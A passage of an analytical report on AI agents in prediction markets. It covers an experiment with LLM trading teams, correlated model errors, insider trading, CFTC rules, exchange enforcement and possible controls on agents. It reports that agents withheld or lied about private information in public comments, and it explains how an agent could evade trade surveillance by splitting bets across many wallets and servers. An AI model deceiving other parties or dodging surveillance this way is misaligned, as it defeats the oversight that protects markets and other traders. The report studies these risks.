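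The evidence from Polymarket is similar. Gomez-Cram and colleagues found about 3% of accounts to be skilled, but only 44% of those skilled traders remained so when the researchers tested them on later data, according to LeCompte's *Wisdom of a Few?*. Some of the original 3% were therefore probably lucky. Accounts that looked like insiders moved prices faster, but only in isolated markets, according to Stephanie's *Polymarket’s “smart money” is just 3% of users, study finds*. If that is right, removing every insider would make little difference to Polymarket's overall accuracy, though it could matter a great deal in a market on a military raid.

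Even when informed traders take part, prices can leave out much of what people know. *How Much Information Is Incorporated into Financial Asset Prices?* (Page and Siemroth, 2021) analyzed 664 experimental markets from five studies in which the experimenters knew exactly what information each trader had. Prices reflected almost all of the public information but less than half of the private information. As a rough illustration, if the traders' private information together justified raising a price from 40 cents to 80, the price would rise to less than 60. The traders were people, so the results don't show whether AI agents would do better.

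### Galanis's experiment with AI agents

Galanis tested this with teams of three agents. In each market, the agents traded on whether a company's profits would exceed £1 million. The answer depended on three facts, such as whether sales in country A would exceed a certain level, and each was equally likely to be a yes or a no. Each agent knew one of the facts in the first three settings and two in the fourth. Every agent also knew the rules and which facts the others could see. Together, the three always had enough information to work out the answer.

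The agents started with £1,000 each and took turns trading with an automated market maker that used the logarithmic rule. Since language models can make arithmetic mistakes, the prompt listed how far various trades would move the price. The table gives the prices that perfect reasoners would produce if each moved the price to their own estimate.

| Setting | "Yes" pays if | The three facts | Ideal price after each trade | Median probability on the truth |
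|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 75¢, 100¢, 100¢ | Nearly 1 |
| Medium | All three are yes | Yes, yes, no | 25¢, 50¢, 0¢ | Nearly 1 |
| Hard | All three are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 25¢, 50¢, 100¢ | 0.73 |
| Very hard | Exactly two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 50¢, 50¢, 0¢ | 0.50 |

The very hard setting is difficult because the agents have to learn from a price that does not move. The first agent sees that facts B and C are both yes. The contract pays nothing if A is also yes and $1 if A is no, so the agent leaves the price at 50 cents. The others can infer from this that B and C are not both no, because if they were, the first agent would have known that "Yes" was worthless.

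The second agent sees that A and C are yes, can't tell what B is, and also leaves the price at 50 cents. If C had been no, this agent would have concluded that B was yes and known the answer, so leaving the price alone reveals that C is yes. The third agent, who can see A and B, now knows that all three facts are yes and sells "Yes" until its price reaches zero.

All four contracts are separable, so by Ostrovsky's theorem ideal traders would always find the truth. Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight models: Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini, and two small open-weight models. Eight teams used three copies of one model, and four mixed different models. The typical market did well in the first two settings, but in the last the median price was no better than a coin flip.

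Across all the first-wave markets, the median squared error was 0.007, but the average was 0.266 because a minority of markets ended with prices strongly favoring the wrong answer. That average is slightly worse than leaving every price at 50 cents, and barely better than the 0.274 of the arbitrary starting prices. More capable teams avoided many of these large errors, though their typical markets were no more accurate.

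The markets were no more accurate when the agents could post public comments, traded for nine rounds instead of three, or were told to think about future rounds. The starting price had no effect on accuracy on average, but it did affect accuracy in the very hard setting.

### Newer models, feedback and withheld information

In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table compares the results with those of the four most capable teams from January, by how many markets ended within 10 cents of the right answer.

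| Setting | Four most capable January teams | April models |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The April models did better in three settings but not in the hardest. In that setting, they were confidently wrong in 10.4% of markets, compared with 30.3% for the January teams as a whole, but 66% of the April models' markets finished near 50 cents. Traders lose less money on such a price than on a confident mistake, but readers can't act on it.

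Telling agents about earlier results did not help either. In a further 1,728 markets, the January models read a summary of which conditions had affected accuracy and profits in the first wave, but they forecast no better and made no more money. They became less open with one another, perhaps because they had read that public comments had not improved accuracy.

When agents could comment, their private explanations averaged 83.5 words and their public comments 40. A comment can be shorter because it omits routine calculations, not because the agent is hiding something, so Galanis had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each comment revealed the agent's private fact, withheld it or lied about it. Agents withheld or lied more in the harder settings, and also after reading the summary.

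The agents were honest at times that made little strategic sense. Markets could last 3, 6 or 9 rounds, and agents revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9 even when they knew that the market would last 9. The first two traders were hardly more open on their last turns, when telling the truth could no longer hurt them.

Most of the agents also lost money. On average, the first to trade lost about £58, the second lost about £100, and the third gained about £20. If the agents had reasoned perfectly, the market maker would have paid each team about £75 for its information. Instead, it made about £140 from each team. Each agent's profit rose with its own capability and fell with the average capability of its team, so a better model helps its owner less when the other agents also use better models.

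### How a three-agent market differs from a real one

In some ways, Galanis's agents had an easier task than agents on Kalshi. They knew the exact starting odds and what kind of information everyone else had, and could always trade at a price quoted by an automated market maker. Agents in real markets also have to decide which facts matter and whether a source is reliable. In experiments with people, *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) found that markets with an automated market maker forecast better than order-book markets, especially on questions with little activity.

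In other ways, accurate prices are easier to reach in real markets. Galanis's teams could not search for new evidence, and nobody outside the team could correct them. On Kalshi, one trader who knows the answer can correct a price without working out what anyone else thinks. Few real contracts depend on a puzzle like the one in the very hard setting. Galanis also notes that people in similar experiments rarely manage more than two steps of reasoning about one another, so a market of human traders might have failed in that setting too. The experiment did not include a human market for comparison.

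The April models are also no longer the best available. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, whose capability index Galanis used, ranked Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra highest. The September version of Galanis's paper covers neither. The improvement between January and April makes it likely that newer models would do better in the easier settings, but gives less reason to expect progress in the very hard one.

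### Evidence from real markets with bots

Bots help keep related prices consistent. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) examined 3,042 markets on basketball games and found only seven occasions during play when a trader could have locked in a profit within a single market. These opportunities lasted a median of 3.6 seconds before automated traders closed them. Opportunities across different markets on the same game were more common. The paper found 290, mostly in the final minutes. But consistent prices can still be wrong. If "Yes" costs 60 cents and "No" costs 40, a trader can't lock in a profit, even if the true chance of "Yes" is 30%.

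Galanis cites studies in which algorithmic trading made shares easier to trade and prices quicker to reflect news, and another in which it reduced the amount of new information that traders gathered. The second effect could matter for prediction markets too, because a firm that spends $5,000 on a poll may stop doing so if bots detect its first purchase of contracts and raise the price before it can buy more.

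None of the field studies described here separates the effect of AI agents on accuracy, bid-ask gaps or human losses from the effects of other changes as these markets grew. This is difficult partly because wallet data do not show whether a person, a fixed-rule bot or an AI agent is in control. Public data are also unreliable for identifying who started a trade. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* found that Polymarket's public data feed agreed with the blockchain on the direction of trading only about 59% of the time. An exchange could get a much clearer answer by randomly choosing which markets agents may trade in.

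### Why better prices can come with bigger losses

Suppose a contract is worth 50 cents, but a rumor makes many ordinary traders willing to pay up to 70. If they trade only with other ordinary traders, the price rises to 70 cents. The buyers' expected losses equal the sellers' expected gains, so ordinary traders as a group lose nothing before fees.

Now suppose an AI agent knows that the rumor is false and offers to sell any number of contracts at 55 cents. The price stays at 55, and the market's expected Brier score improves from 0.29 to about 0.25. But if ordinary traders buy 10,000 contracts from the agent, they can expect to lose $500 as a group. Each buyer gets a better deal than at 70 cents, but the gains that used to go to other ordinary traders now go to the agent's principal.

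The Jerusalem Post reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made $70,000 on Polymarket by staking $440,000 against predictions he considered irrational. An agent could look for such predictions in thousands of markets at once.

Ordinary traders were losing money before AI agents became common. *Predictably Unprofitable* (Investments & Wealth Review, 2026) reports that about 40% of Polymarket users were in profit, but the top 0.1% took roughly half of all gains. Bloomberg counted 100,000 wallets that had lost at least $1,000 (Finance Magnates, *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows*). Users lost at about the same rate as online gamblers at traditional bookmakers (FlowingData, *more people losing money in prediction markets*, 2026). Many of the biggest winners seemed to be professionals placing automated bets, but it isn't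 clear whether they used AI models.

Experience does not seem to protect people from bad bets. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that buyers of long shots lost money at every level of experience, even in markets without fees. The 10% of accounts most inclined to buy long shots made over a quarter of all long-shot purchases the following month, but lost no more per dollar than other buyers. So the losses do not come mainly from a small group of unusually bad gamblers whom an exchange could identify and warn.

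### When agents make the same mistakes

A crowd forecasts well when its members' mistakes cancel out, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this in a simulated market. Ten honest agents using the same model were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent alone, at 70.2%. A standard formula shows why. If n forecasters' errors have an average correlation of r, they are worth

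n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of about 0.68, ten agents are worth 1.4, and a million are worth less than 1.5.

Using models from different companies may not make their errors much more independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 Metaculus questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Spiro puts the usual figure for people at 0.1 to 0.3. However, forecasters who all answer 50% on every question also have perfectly correlated errors, because each outcome makes them all wrong by the same amount in the same direction. The 0.77 therefore includes unavoidable uncertainty as well as the models' shared mistakes.

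*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, a market full of AI agents could be wrong less often but have fewer traders betting against the mistakes that remain.

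Spiro found no measurable spread of these shared errors to human forecasters. After ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, Metaculus users' forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but no more than one would expect from people learning the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it can't rule one out. Metaculus users were also far more accurate than the models at the time, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.161 for the best of the three, so they had little reason to copy them. Forecasters have more reason to do so now that the best AI teams forecast about as well as professionals.

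## Rules, surveillance and the dispute over banning informed trading

The CFTC spent much of 2026 writing rules for prediction markets, and Congress considered several bills. None of the CFTC's measures is a general ban on trading on better information, though Kalshi's rules come close to one.

| Measure | Latest step | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CFTC enforcement advisory | Published 25 February | Restates existing law |
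| CFTC staff advisory on "mention" contracts | Published 22 September | Guidance to exchanges |
| CFTC rule asserting exclusive authority | Proposed in October | Not final |
| CFTC rule on reporting trades | Adopted 23 November | Final |
| CFTC rule on advertising and retail customers | Proposed 3 December | Not final |
| CFTC rule on which contracts it may prohibit | Adopted 4 December | Takes effect 60 days after official publication |
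| Bill on federal officials' trading | Introduced 9 January | Has passed neither chamber |
| Bill on campaign staff's trading | Introduced 12 May | Has passed neither chamber |
| DEATH BETS Act | Passed the Senate on 19 November | Awaits a House vote |

### The CFTC's advisories and rules

The February advisory discussed the YouTube editor and the political candidate whom Kalshi had punished. It listed already illegal practices, from misappropriation to wash trading, according to the text Mondo Visione republished. It also reminded exchanges of their duty to police trading. In March, CFTC staff restated the exchanges' obligations in a broadly supportive letter, and the agency asked the public whether it should regulate event contracts further, Regulatory Oversight reports. Its questions covered insider trading, according to Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*.

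The rule of 4 December concerns contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity. Congress lets the CFTC prohibit these if they are contrary to the public interest. In 2024 the agency proposed to prohibit all of them automatically, but it withdrew that proposal in February 2026. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) describes the two steps that replace it. The CFTC first decides whether a contract's settlement depends on something that happens in one of those activities. If so, it decides whether that particular contract is contrary to the public interest.

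The narrow first step could matter for contracts like the ones Van Dyke allegedly bought. A soldier who knew about the raid could profit from a contract on whether US forces will be in Venezuela or from one on whether Maduro will be out of power. The first probably depends on an act of war, but the second also pays if Maduro resigns, so an exchange could argue that it does not involve war.

The second step gives exchanges a reason to keep insiders out. The factors in the June draft of the rule included the risk that confidential information would leak or that traders would misuse it, according to Mondaq's *Rewriting the Rulebook*. Another factor was whether the exchange had safeguards, such as barring groups likely to have inside information.

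The November rule on reporting trades could do more to expose insiders. The version the CFTC proposed in June would require exchanges to collect every customer's occupation and employer (Breen, *CFTC Proposes Employer, Occupation Reporting Requirement for Prediction Market Traders*). Previously, exchanges had to give the CFTC identifying information about traders only if they kept it. That caused few problems when most customers traded through brokers, who filed their own reports on large traders, but many customers now trade event contracts directly.

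The September advisory covers contracts on whether someone will say certain words, attend an event or interact with another person (*CFTC Issues Staff Advisory on "Mention Market" Event Contracts*, 2026). CFTC staff warned that these contracts carry a heightened risk of manipulation and that exchanges must address this risk before listing them (Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*). George Santos had settled the CFTC's case over such a contract less than two months earlier. The advisory does not ban these contracts, but by mid-November Kalshi had paused trading in contracts on President Trump's public remarks.

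In October the CFTC also proposed rules stating that it has "exclusive jurisdiction" over event contracts on sport, politics and culture, and that states cannot regulate them (Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*).

Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the SEC regulates swaps on events at a single company that directly affect the company's financial statements, condition or obligations. This seems to include a contract on quarterly earnings, but probably not a contract on whether the chief executive will say a particular word. In 1993, CFTC staff let a University of Iowa research market offer political contracts but referred its contracts on company earnings to the SEC, according to the CFTC's account in the Federal Register (2026). In 2010, however, the CFTC cited company earnings and mergers as examples of subjects covered by contracts already listed on exchanges it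 regulates. If the SEC has jurisdiction over an earnings contract, Rule 10b-5 applies to it, and ordinary customers can trade it only on a registered securities exchange.

### Bills in Congress

Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the *Public Integrity in Financial Prediction Markets Act of 2026* six days after the Maduro raid. His office's statement, *In Response to Suspicious Polymarket Trade Preceding Maduro Operation* (2026), cites the $400,000 payout on a Polymarket bet placed before the raid. The bill would bar elected federal officials and specified staff from trading contracts on government policy, government actions or political outcomes if they have material nonpublic information. According to PolicyRisk's summary, it would also apply if they "could reasonably obtain" such information through their duties.

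That last condition would make cases much easier to prove. Prosecutors would only need to show that an official could have learned something through the job, while the Eddie Murphy rule requires them to show that the official did. The drawback is that some officials could not bet on the basis of newspaper reports, though this would hardly affect the accuracy of any price. But the bill covers only people who trade "knowingly", so an official whose agent traded without being asked might still escape liability.

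In May, Torres and Seth Moulton introduced a bill to stop people who work for campaigns from trading on unreleased polls, fundraising figures and candidates' plans. Rule 180.1 can already apply to someone who has promised the campaign confidentiality, so Torres's office overstates a little when it says that "nothing clearly prohibits" a campaign pollster or consultant from doing this under current law (*Reps. Torres And Moulton Introduce Bill*, 2026). But many volunteers and consultants have made no clear promise, and the bill would make it clear that they can't trade on this information either.

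The DEATH BETS Act would restrict contracts rather than traders. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill* that it would stop exchanges and clearinghouses under the CFTC from offering contracts on terrorism, assassination, a person's death, war or US military operations. The ban would also cover contracts that depend mainly on someone's death without mentioning it. The Senate's vote made it the first bill about the industry to pass either chamber. If the House does not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one, when Democrats, who have been the industry's most vocal critics, will control both chambers.

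The DEATH BETS Act would not reach Polymarket's offshore venue, because the CFTC does not regulate it. Most of the suspicious war bets that researchers have found were placed there. Closing the US markets might send more of this trading to that venue.

### How Kalshi and Polymarket enforce their own rules

Exchanges can act faster than prosecutors because they do not have to prove a crime. Customers agree to follow an exchange's rules, and if one breaks them, the exchange can block the trade, fine the customer, close the account or refer the case to the CFTC.

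Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and passed that number in the first three months of 2026, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). Its staff search social media and employment records for links between suspicious bettors and the events they bet on. For elections, the exchange compares customers' names with the salaried campaign staff listed in Federal Election Commission records. Robert DeNault, Kalshi's head of enforcement, told ABC News in May that this had prevented "hundreds of cases of insider trading".

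That number is hard to interpret. In July, Kalshi said it had blocked "dozens" of campaign staffers, according to NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026). The two figures are compatible if each staffer tried several times. A blocked staffer did not necessarily have inside information, and at least one staffer showed NPR trades made despite the block. Matching names against salaried staff would also miss volunteers and staffers' spouses and friends.

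In June, Polymarket hired Shana Bautista, a former FBI official, to lead its investigations. Her team of 16 covers Polymarket's US and offshore venues. Its software combines social media, election records, and data from banks and crypto companies, and sends an alert when a user shows enough warning signs. Bautista told NPR that the team had investigated "dozens" of bets on the midterm elections. A person familiar with the cases said that Polymarket had referred at least two to the CFTC.

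The team gets "hundreds of alerts a day". If that means 300, each of the 16 members has about 25 minutes per alert in an eight-hour day, with no time left for longer investigations, so most alerts must get only a brief look. Bautista also said that her team had been able to identify who the users potentially were in every case it had worked on. This is plausible, because traders usually have to go through a company that knows their name to exchange crypto for dollars. But nobody outside Polymarket can check the claim, and it doesn't cover traders who never triggered an alert.

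An exchange that holds its customers' money can freeze an account during an investigation, but it has to act before the customer withdraws. Van Dyke allegedly took out most of his money on the day of the raid.

### What surveillance software can miss

In August 2025 the CFTC announced that it was replacing a 1990s surveillance system with Nasdaq software that alerts staff to suspicious trading across markets. NPR reports that the agency has so far left most policing of prediction markets to the exchanges.

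Employer data would be more useful to AI-based surveillance than trading patterns. A language model could read the settlement rule for a contract on Google's search rankings, work out that Google's employees may know the answer, and check whether any buyers work there. It could do this for thousands of contracts a day. But the system's error rate would be hard to measure because there are few confirmed insiders to test it on.

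The employer rule only covers registered exchanges. On Polymarket's offshore venue, a regulator can see every trade but not who the trader works for. An agent can also make the trading pattern hard to see by splitting a bet among many wallets. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's study, for example, looked at bets of at least $2,500 within an hour. An agent that split a $33,000 bet equally among 20 wallets would bet $1,650 from each, below that threshold.

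Investigators can still link the wallets if the money came from one source or if they trade in the same order each time. Bautista described looking for several new wallets that trade in short bursts from the same device. An agent could get around the device check by running each wallet on a different rented server, but it would still have to fund the wallets and collect the winnings. On Kalshi, the principal would need 20 people to lend their verified identities, and any of them could later become a witness.

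An employer's name also doesn't show what an agent can read. A freelance designer may truthfully enter "self-employed" as their employer even though their agent has access to six clients' unreleased products.

### The argument over informed trading

The dispute over banning informed trading is mainly about traders who have broken no promise, and about how far the law should go to stop those who have. Almost nobody defends a soldier who bets on a classified plan.

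Macey and Enriques argue against a general ban on trading with nonpublic information. Their case has four premises:

1. Accurate prices are the main thing of value that prediction markets produce.
2. Trades by better-informed people usually make prices more accurate.
3. A general ban would discourage those trades.
4. Existing rules on misappropriation, ethics and classified information can deal with real breaches of confidence.

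Robin Hanson, the economist who devised the logarithmic market scoring rule, has argued that a market meant to produce accurate prices should let insiders trade.

Most prediction-market customers are not paying for a forecast. According to CFTC figures quoted by Gayed, about 1.55 million accounts traded roughly $6 billion of sports contracts in December 2025. Supporters of informed trading can answer that people who bet for fun still help pay for accurate prices. That is a good answer when somebody uses the price to make a decision, but a poor one for a basketball game, where a leaked injury report improves the forecast a few hours early and helps almost nobody except the person who bets on it.

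An insider's purchase usually moves the price towards the truth. Opponents of insider trading reply that fear of insiders drives away other traders, including those who do research. The evidence suggests that insiders improve prices in isolated markets but add little to accuracy overall. Supporters have a stronger case when they defend research, because a ban on trading with any nonpublic information would have stopped Théo from using his own poll.

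**Theft from the source.** An employee who bets on an employer's plans takes information that the employer wanted to keep private. Macey and Enriques agree, but they would use the existing rules to protect the employer's secret, not the trader on the other side of the bet. Opponents can reply that those rules have gaps. *Blaszczak* and *Chastain* make it harder to treat some secrets as property, and a stranger who overhears a secret can usually trade on it. Macey and Enriques do not consider the limits of the property theory a regulatory gap, because other duties also apply. They are probably right about federal officials, since the Eddie Murphy rule requires neither property nor deception, but their case is weaker for campaign volunteers.

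**Losses to other traders.** Opponents of informed trading consider it unfair that someone who sells a contract to an insider has almost no chance of winning. Macey and Enriques answer that nearly every trade involves unequal information, and that US courts abandoned fairness as the basis of insider trading law for this reason. A seller loses the same amount to an agent that deduced the answer from flight records. Losses alone are therefore a poor reason to ban only insiders, and a better reason to warn customers whom they may be trading against or to stop exchanges from advertising these contracts as easy money. The CFTC's December proposal would restrict "risk-free" bonuses and undisclosed payments to influencers.

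A bet on a military raid can warn the target even if the bettor makes no profit, and punishing the bettor afterwards does not help the soldiers who carried out the raid. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has called markets on conflict a "complicated question" but defended them as a source of information. An early warning could help civilians near a war, but the more a price depends on a secret attack plan, the more it also helps the defending army. Macey and Enriques would refuse to list contracts that create severe incentives to reveal confidential information, so on this point they are close to the opponents of informed trading.

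Holman, in *Public Citizen Comment to CFTC on Regulating Prediction Markets*, argues that contracts on elections and geopolitical events are contrary to the public interest. He compares them with contracts on war and terrorism, which officials with inside information can abuse and which may tempt people to manipulate the events for profit. Macey and Enriques would exclude only contracts whose outcomes traders can influence, particularly ones on small details. Their test would exclude a contract on which words a senator will use but could allow one on who wins a national election, because few traders can change that result. Rajiv Sethi told NPR that a falling price in an election market can itself hurt a campaign by making the candidate look like a loser.

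The case against a general ban is strong because such a ban would punish people for doing research. This objection does not apply to narrower bans on trading by people whose jobs give them secrets. Torres's two bills would prevent little or no research, and officials could still bet on other things.

### Measures aimed at agents

The federal measures above apply to exchanges, contracts or groups of people, and none is aimed specifically at AI agents. In December 2024, CFTC staff reminded the firms they oversee that existing obligations still apply when those firms use AI. Robinhood's terms mention agents but make the customer responsible for them.

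Regulators and exchanges could go further in at least five ways.

| Measure | What it could stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Register agents | Little by itself, but it shows who runs each one | Agents that nobody registers |
| Tie each account to a principal | Trades on an employer's secrets | Bought tips, clients' files and relatives' accounts |
| Log information sources | Tips, private files and break-ins, if someone checks | Secrets that the principal learned elsewhere |
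| Separate confidential files from trading tools | Trades on the principal's own files | Bought tips and break-ins |
| Refuse risky contracts | Every route to profit in those contracts | Secrets about other events, and other venues |

The first four would still let an agent commission a poll or infer a merger from flight records. This is an advantage because both are lawful and can make prices more accurate.

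In 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation AT, which would have required some automated trading firms to register and keep their source code available to the agency. Firms objected strongly to the source code provision, and the CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020. Registering AI agents would help researchers measure their effect on prices, which wallet data can't show. But the principals of the agents most likely to misuse information would not register them, and an agent can also write a simple bot to trade in its place.

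Kalshi already ties each account to a verified person. It could also ask whether software controls the account, and apply that person's trading restrictions to the agent. A Google employee's agent could then not bet on Google's search rankings, whether the employee or the agent chose the bet. These measures would not stop a stranger's agent from trading on a poll bought from a campaign worker, because the stranger has no link to the campaign. They would also have little effect offshore unless Polymarket required names there.

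A record of every page, file and message that an agent read before a trade would help investigators tell whether it traded on an inference or a leak. The broker or exchange should keep this log, since a principal could edit a private copy. However, a complete log could expose an employer's confidential email by copying it to another company. Storing only each source's name, the time and a digital fingerprint of the text would reduce that risk and still let investigators check a document against the log later. No log would show that a principal had heard a secret at dinner and then told the agent to research that company.

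Box office futures offer an older model for keeping secrets away from traders. In June 2010 the CFTC approved contracts on a film's opening box office receipts. According to the Federal Register, the exchange's rules required studios that traded contracts on their own films to set up internal barriers to information, and barred employees who compiled the receipts from trading. Congress banned box office futures the following month, so the barriers were never really tested.

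For an AI agent, the equivalent is to have one agent read the work inbox and another trade, with no messages or shared memory between them. Robinhood's separate account for agents does not achieve this, because it limits the money an agent can use but not the files it can read. Of the five measures, separation probably offers the most protection for the least effort. It acts before the trade and blocks an agent's easiest route to a secret, which requires neither a seller nor a break-in. But it depends on the principal's cooperation, so it prevents accidents better than deliberate insider trading.

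**Refusing contracts.** Refusing to list a contract is the most reliable of the five measures on the exchange that adopts it, especially against agents that use many wallets, because the exchange doesn't need to know who would have traded, whether an agent was involved or where the information came from. It also means losing the forecast that the contract would have produced. A forecast of which words a chief executive will say has almost no value, but a forecast of an interest rate decision has much more. A few officials also know that decision in advance, but barring them and their staff from trading would be better than refusing the contract.
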